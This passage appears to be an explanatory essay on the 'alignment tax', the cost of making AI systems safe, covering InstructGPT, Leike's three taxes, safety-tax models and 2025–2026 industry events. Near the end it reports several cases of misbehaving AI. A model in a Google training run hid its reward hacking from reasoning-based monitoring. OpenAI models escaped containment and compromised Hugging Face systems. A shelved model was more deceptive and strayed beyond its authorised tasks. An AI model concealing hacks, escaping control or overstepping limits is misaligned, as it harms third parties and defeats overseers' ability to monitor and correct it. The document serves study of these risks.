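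People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. But Ouyang and colleagues reported that scores fell on several standard tests, especially SQuAD and DROP (answering questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a text), and a French-to-English translation test. They called this an example of an alignment tax.

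To reduce it, they mixed some of GPT-3's original training, predicting ordinary text, into the reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone can weaken abilities that the reward model does not score. The mixture recovered most of the lost performance, and people liked the answers just as much. Training the largest model on examples and then with reinforcement learning took about 65 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training.

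Anthropic then compared models before and after its own RLHF training. *Helpful and Harmless AI Alignment Training Improves Performance on Almost All NLP Evaluations*, HackerNoon's republication of the researchers' text, reports average accuracy on seven tests. When the models answered without first seeing worked examples, the training made small models worse and larger ones better, much as the prompt had done on the coding tests.

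These comparisons measure something narrower than the tax Christiano described, which was the cost of insisting on an AI that robustly tries to do what its operator wants. The drop in test scores after training is the performance lost to that particular training, and the trained model may still not be aligned in Christiano's sense. The maze AI would get a perfect score on any test that put the arrows in the usual place. If making it reliable would require much more work, the performance lost in its existing training is a poor estimate of the full tax.

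The meaning of "aligned" had changed as well. Askell and colleagues used it to mean helpful, honest and harmless, so their ideal assistant refuses to help someone build a bomb, while an intent-aligned assistant working for that person might help.

### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, who had worked on InstructGPT and led alignment research at OpenAI, described three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. A development tax is the money and effort that go into aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing power and payments to people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before the aligned model is ready.

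Others had already divided competitiveness in similar ways. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguished performance, cost and date competitiveness. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asked whether a team could use a training method without losing its lead, and separately whether the resulting system would do the jobs people want from advanced AI.

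Leike also proposed measuring the tax on performance as the extra computing power needed to get an aligned model back to its old score. When alignment lowers a model's score on some task, developers can often raise it again by using more computing power when the model answers, for instance by having it write several answers and keeping the best.

If the model needs to write *n* answers on a fraction *p* of its tasks, and one answer on the rest, then:

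tax = *p* × (*n* − 1)

A model that must always take the best of two answers does twice the work, a tax of 100 per cent. If it needs the best of four on 10 per cent of tasks, the tax is 30 per cent. Out of 100 tasks, it writes 40 answers for the ten hard ones and 90 for the others, making 130 instead of 100. Leike's post gives the tax in this case as 40 per cent, but a reader pointed out that the model would have written one of the four answers anyway.

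This measure is much closer to the talk's idea of a tax than a drop in test scores. It works only for abilities that someone has tested and losses that extra answers can make up. Extra answers may not help when a model refuses a legitimate request, because it might refuse every time. Leike noted that refusals and content restrictions could add a performance tax that the comparisons of InstructGPT with GPT-3 did not include.

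Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT's development tax was 5 to 20 per cent of the cost of developing GPT-3. This is several times its share of the computing power, because most of the effort went into people and software. Much of this cost does not grow with the model, so its share should fall as models get larger, as Christiano had hoped when he asked for a sublinear cost. The delay also shrank, from about nine months for GPT-3 to about three once OpenAI could reuse its data and code. Leike warned against extrapolating from this, because the same methods will stop working when models do things that people struggle to evaluate, and the tools for supervising those models were still under development.

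How much each tax matters depends on the competition. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the first very capable AI improves itself so quickly that its owners gain control of the future. A project that finishes 100 days later loses, even if its system is twice as good and costs half as much. In another scenario, billions of AIs gradually take over the economy, and cost and performance matter far more than an early start.

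Leike thought that in a market for language models even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive, since customers can easily switch to a competitor. He gave the example of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He added that the products differed in other ways, so the safety measures may not have been the reason.

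AI systems that do alignment research are a different case, because they don't have to win customers. Suppose unaligned systems could do this research for 1 per cent of the cost of developing the next generation of AI. With a performance tax of 1,000 per cent, the research would cost 11 times as much, or 11 per cent of the development cost, which a company could afford. Leike thought that even a hundredfold tax might be acceptable, depending on the figures. In this example, the research would then cost about as much as developing the new AI, but if the untaxed cost were 0.1 per cent, it would cost only about 10 per cent as much.

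The argument assumes that the alignment tax doesn't rise much from one generation of systems to the next, since otherwise the increases compound. If researchers instead need to find a single solution that works for all future systems, they pay for it only once, but people might not raise enough money in time. In both cases, a long delay could still be disastrous. If alignment research fell behind, people would have to slow or pause the rest of AI development, which Leike expected to be very difficult to coordinate. He therefore wanted researchers to start automating alignment work as early as possible and worry less about how efficiently the AI did it.

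## 2023 to 2026: whether the tax must be paid, and by whom

Leike assumed in his estimates that the alignment tax is above zero. In September 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, questioned this in *The case for a negative alignment tax*. Its researchers suggested that some techniques might make an AI more capable by aligning it. Developers would then want to use these techniques even if they didn't care about safety.

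### Could the tax be negative?

AE Studio surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70 per cent disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance AI's capabilities, and about 65 per cent disagreed that alignment and capabilities are mutually exclusive goals. The respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capabilities work than they were. These answers don't show how large the tax is, because a researcher can welcome capability gains from alignment research and still expect a safe system to cost more than a dangerous one.

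AE Studio's main example was RLHF. GPT-4 is better behaved and far more useful than its base model, and all the major developers use RLHF, including some that seem to care little about alignment. Another example was o1, an OpenAI model that reasons step by step before answering, which did four times as well on a difficult test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The best case the company could imagine was a technique that would remove the risk of human extinction and improve AI so much that nobody could compete without it, so developers would not need to be persuaded to use it.

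One reader replied that in RLHF, the people who rate answers usually reward helpfulness and harmlessness together. If developers told them to reward only helpfulness, the model would probably be at least as capable and refuse less often, so harmlessness would still carry an alignment tax. Another reader pointed out that alignment work that improves a company's model is still a tax if the same money could have bought more capability elsewhere. AE Studio answered that alignment techniques might sometimes be the cheapest way to get a particular capability.

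A further reply distinguished the average effect of alignment work on AI's usefulness from the gap in difficulty between the nearest safe transformative AI and the nearest dangerous one. (Transformative AI would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution.) The average effect can be good while the gap remains large. Suppose a dangerous system costs $100 million and an equally capable safe one costs $140 million. Alignment researchers then find a training method that cuts these costs to $80 million and $110 million. Every developer adopts it, but the safe system still costs 37.5 per cent more.

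RLHF may improve both safety and capability. AE Studio accepted that useful alignment techniques don't necessarily make safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI, but thought that techniques with both benefits would draw developers towards safer designs. This is plausible if the safety benefit is real and developers can't easily get the capability without it.

### A tax that rises and falls

People sometimes talk about alignment as a problem to solve once, and sometimes as a tax to pay forever. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, combined the two by letting the tax vary with the power of the technology. At each level of capability:

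safety tax = *S* ÷ *C*

*C* is the total investment needed to reach that level, and *S* is the total investment in safety needed to keep the technology safe at that level. If a safe system costs *C* + *S* and an unsafe one costs *C*, this is the same ratio as in the formula for the alignment tax.

For some problems, *S* stops growing once someone finds a solution. Fire-resistant materials, for example, also work in buildings much larger than the ones people first used them in. In computer security, *S* keeps rising because new systems create new openings for attack. Most problems share features of both cases. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but each use still reduces efficiency a little.

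Here is an invented example for AI:

| Capability | Investment in capability | Investment in safety | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $1 billion | $50 million | 5% |
| Medium | $10 billion | $5 billion | 50% |
| High | $100 billion | $8 billion | 8% |

Developers who had agreed to a steady 10 per cent tax would have been safe at low and high levels of capability but unsafe in between, even though the problem looks nearly solved by the end. Cotton-Barratt therefore thought that how high the tax peaks probably mattered most for coordination. A tax that never exceeds 0.1 per cent should be fairly easy to pay, while one that reaches a thousand times the spending on capability would require very serious coordination.

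He expected the suddenness of the peak to matter next. In the example, developers moving from low to medium capability have to put more than a third of their new spending into safety. If that move took ten years, they could train people and negotiate rules, but after a sudden jump they might have to stop almost all other work while safety caught up.

AI could produce such a jump by speeding up its own development. In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the tax depends on which research AI automates first. If automation cut the cost of reaching medium capability from $10 billion to $2.5 billion but left the cost of safety research unchanged, the tax would rise from 50 to 200 per cent. If automation helped safety research more, the tax would fall. He thought capabilities research might be easier to automate early, because gains in capability are easier to measure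 than gains in safety.

Cotton-Barratt tentatively suggested that the alignment tax would peak at mild to moderate superintelligence. He thought AI systems about as smart as people would find it hard to build an independent power base. By the time of strong superintelligence, he thought, earlier systems would have worked out much of the theory of aligning their successors. In between, AI might be superhuman at some kinds of research and poor at others. He wanted people to prepare politically for a high alignment tax in that period, and to speed up uses of AI that could help them get through it.

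Will Aldred, a commenter, doubted that superintelligent systems would reason well about philosophy by default. He put the chance that an intent-aligned one would avoid causing a catastrophe through bad philosophy at 30 or 40 per cent. Cotton-Barratt replied that he was relying on a weaker skill, reasoning about factual questions that nobody can yet test, such as whether a better-informed user would find a plan terrible. Aldred said this skill falls outside Christiano's definition of intent alignment. Aldred seems to be right, since Christiano counts an assistant as aligned even if it buys apples by mistake for someone who prefers oranges. The safety tax therefore includes some of the work of making systems competent, and could be high even if intent alignment took little effort.

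### Paying only for the dangerous tasks

A high alignment tax would be easier to bear if it applied to only some of an AI's tasks. Developers could reserve burdensome precautions, such as extra monitoring or a more thoroughly vetted model, for the few tasks that could lead to a catastrophe. Similarly, banks let only a few trusted employees move money directly and make everyone else send a request.

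If 1 per cent of tasks cost 20 times as much and the rest cost the same as before, the total is:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.19

The tax is 1,900 per cent on the dangerous tasks but averages 19 per cent across all tasks. That average is above the 10 per cent that worried Leike, but a developer could raise prices only for the dangerous tasks.

The saving depends on sorting the tasks correctly. An AI with bad aims could do harm during a task that looks routine, for example by leaving a flaw in ordinary software and exploiting it later. Checking for this would add to the cost of every task. The share of dangerous tasks might also grow. If AI systems did much of the work of building their successors, perhaps 10 per cent of tasks would need the expensive treatment, and the total cost would rise by 190 per cent. So the argument is strongest where people can confine dangerous powers to a small part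 of the system, as a bank does, and weaker where they have to guess which tasks matter.

### What safety training costs a reasoning model

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much reasoning performance models lose when they are given safety training after learning to reason step by step. They trained their main model, the 32-billion-parameter s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful requests, using one of two datasets. SafeChain contains long chains of reasoning, while DirectRefusal gives a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by an immediate refusal. They then tested the model on mathematics and science questions and on 1,000 new harmful requests. Another model judged whether its answers to the new requests were harmful.

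| Stage of training | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After adding SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After adding DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal eliminated nearly all the harmful answers but left the model less accurate than it had been before learning to reason. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, so the tax was almost entirely a loss of performance. The results complicate AE Studio's use of o1 as an example, because reasoning training alone made the model tested here much less safe.

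The tax differed between models. SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek-based model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by only one percentage point, but it also reduced the model's harmful answers only from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. With SafeChain, another model, LIMO, lost eight points on GPQA, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their experiment doesn't show that it is unavoidable in general. Training on DirectRefusal teaches a model to think briefly as well as to refuse, which may account for some of the lost accuracy. They also trained on safety data alone, without mixing in data from the model's original training, which had helped with InstructGPT.

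*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) covers several later methods that reduced the tax but left a slight loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one approach, in which safety training leaves the parameters most important for reasoning frozen. Another, from Niu and colleagues (2026), restricts safety training to changes that should leave general abilities intact. According to Young's *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (2026), this second method lowered performance by less than 1 per cent on most tests, with the largest loss, 2.67 per cent, on mathematics and coding.

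Some researchers now define the tax so that it cannot be negative. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes another method for reasoning models, defines it as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance improves.

### Predicting the tax from a model's insides

Young wanted to calculate the tax before any safety training takes place. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and one can picture each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to a direction in this space, so that moving a point that way makes the model's behaviour safer. Each capability has a direction too, and together these directions span the capability subspace. The tax rate is:

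τ = ‖P*v*‖²

Here *v* is an arrow of length 1 in the safety direction, and P*v* is its projection onto the capability subspace, like a shadow on a floor. The rate is the square of the projection's length. With a single capability, it equals the squared cosine of the angle between the safety and capability directions, so the rate is 0 at 90 degrees and 0.5², or 0.25, at 60 degrees.

At a rate of 0.25, developers who accept no loss of capability can still get √(1 − 0.25), or about 87 per cent, of the safety gain that a change of the same size could give without that restriction. The rate is not the share of its ability that the model loses.

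Squaring the shadow's length also removes its sign, so the rate doesn't show whether safety and capability help or hinder each other. The rate is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, but a move in the safety direction increases capability at 60 degrees and reduces it at 120. Young writes that at a rate of 1, any safety gain requires a loss of capability. But the rate is also 1 when the two directions are identical, and by the paper's own formulas safety and capability then rise together. The rate measures how entangled the two are, and the sign is also needed to tell a tax from a negative tax.

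Young predicts that the tax on some abilities, such as arithmetic and translation, will shrink in larger models, because a space with more dimensions has more room to keep unrelated things apart. Persuasive writing and chemistry should keep some of their tax, because the same skills serve honest and harmful purposes. Researchers could test this by measuring the angles in models of different sizes, but the paper has no experiments of its own.

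The theory assumes that models represent safety and capability as linear directions, and it applies only to small changes and average behaviour. Someone looking for a prompt that breaks the model could still find one. Young also takes the safety direction as given. If developers have picked a direction that only makes a model sound safe, the formula will give the capability lost by making it sound safer.

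### A cheap fix that hid the problem

Google had an example of this in October 2026. In a small training run, a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task properly) had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the results in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

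Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, mentions of hacking were about as frequent at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

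The run was not part of any model that Google released, but Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, used it to explain why the company avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning. The model in that run was hacking more, and its developers had become less able to notice, yet anyone who measured alignment by reading its reasoning would have seen a large improvement for almost no tax. A low measured tax is therefore good news only if the measure of alignment is sound.

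### Who pays

Christiano had meanwhile written about how to get developers to pay the tax. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (October 2023), he supported policies under which a company commits to having specified protections in place before its AI reaches specified abilities, and to pausing if the protections aren't ready. He thought good policies could greatly reduce the risk and would make effective regulation more likely. He also thought even very good policies would leave some risk, and that a lasting, enforced global pause that included hardware would reduce it further. But he expected such a pause to be costly and politically difficult, and didn't want it to be the only option.

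A company that makes such a commitment agrees to pay a tax before it knows its size. OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of what this can involve, although calling it payment of the alignment tax is an interpretation.

During internal security tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models broke out of the environment meant to contain them. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons for stronger safeguards, this incident and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber ability. The same day, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused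 its frontier training and moved resources to safety.

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

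In Leike's terms, the shelved release looks like a time-to-deployment tax, and the work redirected to safety looks like a development tax. Their size is hard to judge from outside. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was also short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company in that position might give up less by pausing a training run than one with spare processors.

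A company that bears the alignment tax alone can also lose ground to its rivals. That September, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said AI companies might need to slow down as AI took over more research and became harder to monitor (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). Siddiqui reported that chief executive Sam Altman had told staff about the possibility of coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies. A coordinated pause would be the negotiated agreement in Christiano's tree.

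On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

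The allegation may fail, but the threat of such suits gives companies a reason not to negotiate. The threat also comes from customers, who might bear part of the tax through higher prices or a longer wait for better products. Governments can reduce the legal risk by setting the requirements themselves, because companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with one another. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action by AI companies and for government measures that change their incentives and help them coordinate. It left the detailed proposals on pacing for later.

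### Google DeepMind's four kinds of risk

Many of the costs in these events had little to do with an AI's motives. Some precautions guard against people who would use a model to attack computer systems, and a well-aligned model might help them do it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated such cases in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which divides the risks from advanced AI into four groups:

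- **Misuse:** a user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the AI causes harm without realising that it will.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

Shah had discussed Christiano's tree in 2019, but the four groups are best treated as a parallel to it. The distinction between misalignment and mistakes roughly matches Christiano's between intent and competence. The bookkeeping AI that fails to recognise a loan makes a mistake, while the one that recognises it but still reports a false profit is misaligned. Structural risks belong mostly under the tree's branch for coping with AI's impacts.

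Christiano's tree has no separate box for misuse. Shah and colleagues judge the AI against its developer's intentions rather than its operator's, which makes the user a possible source of danger. They concentrate on technical defences against misuse and misalignment, which a single developer can build and pay for, unlike defences against structural risks.
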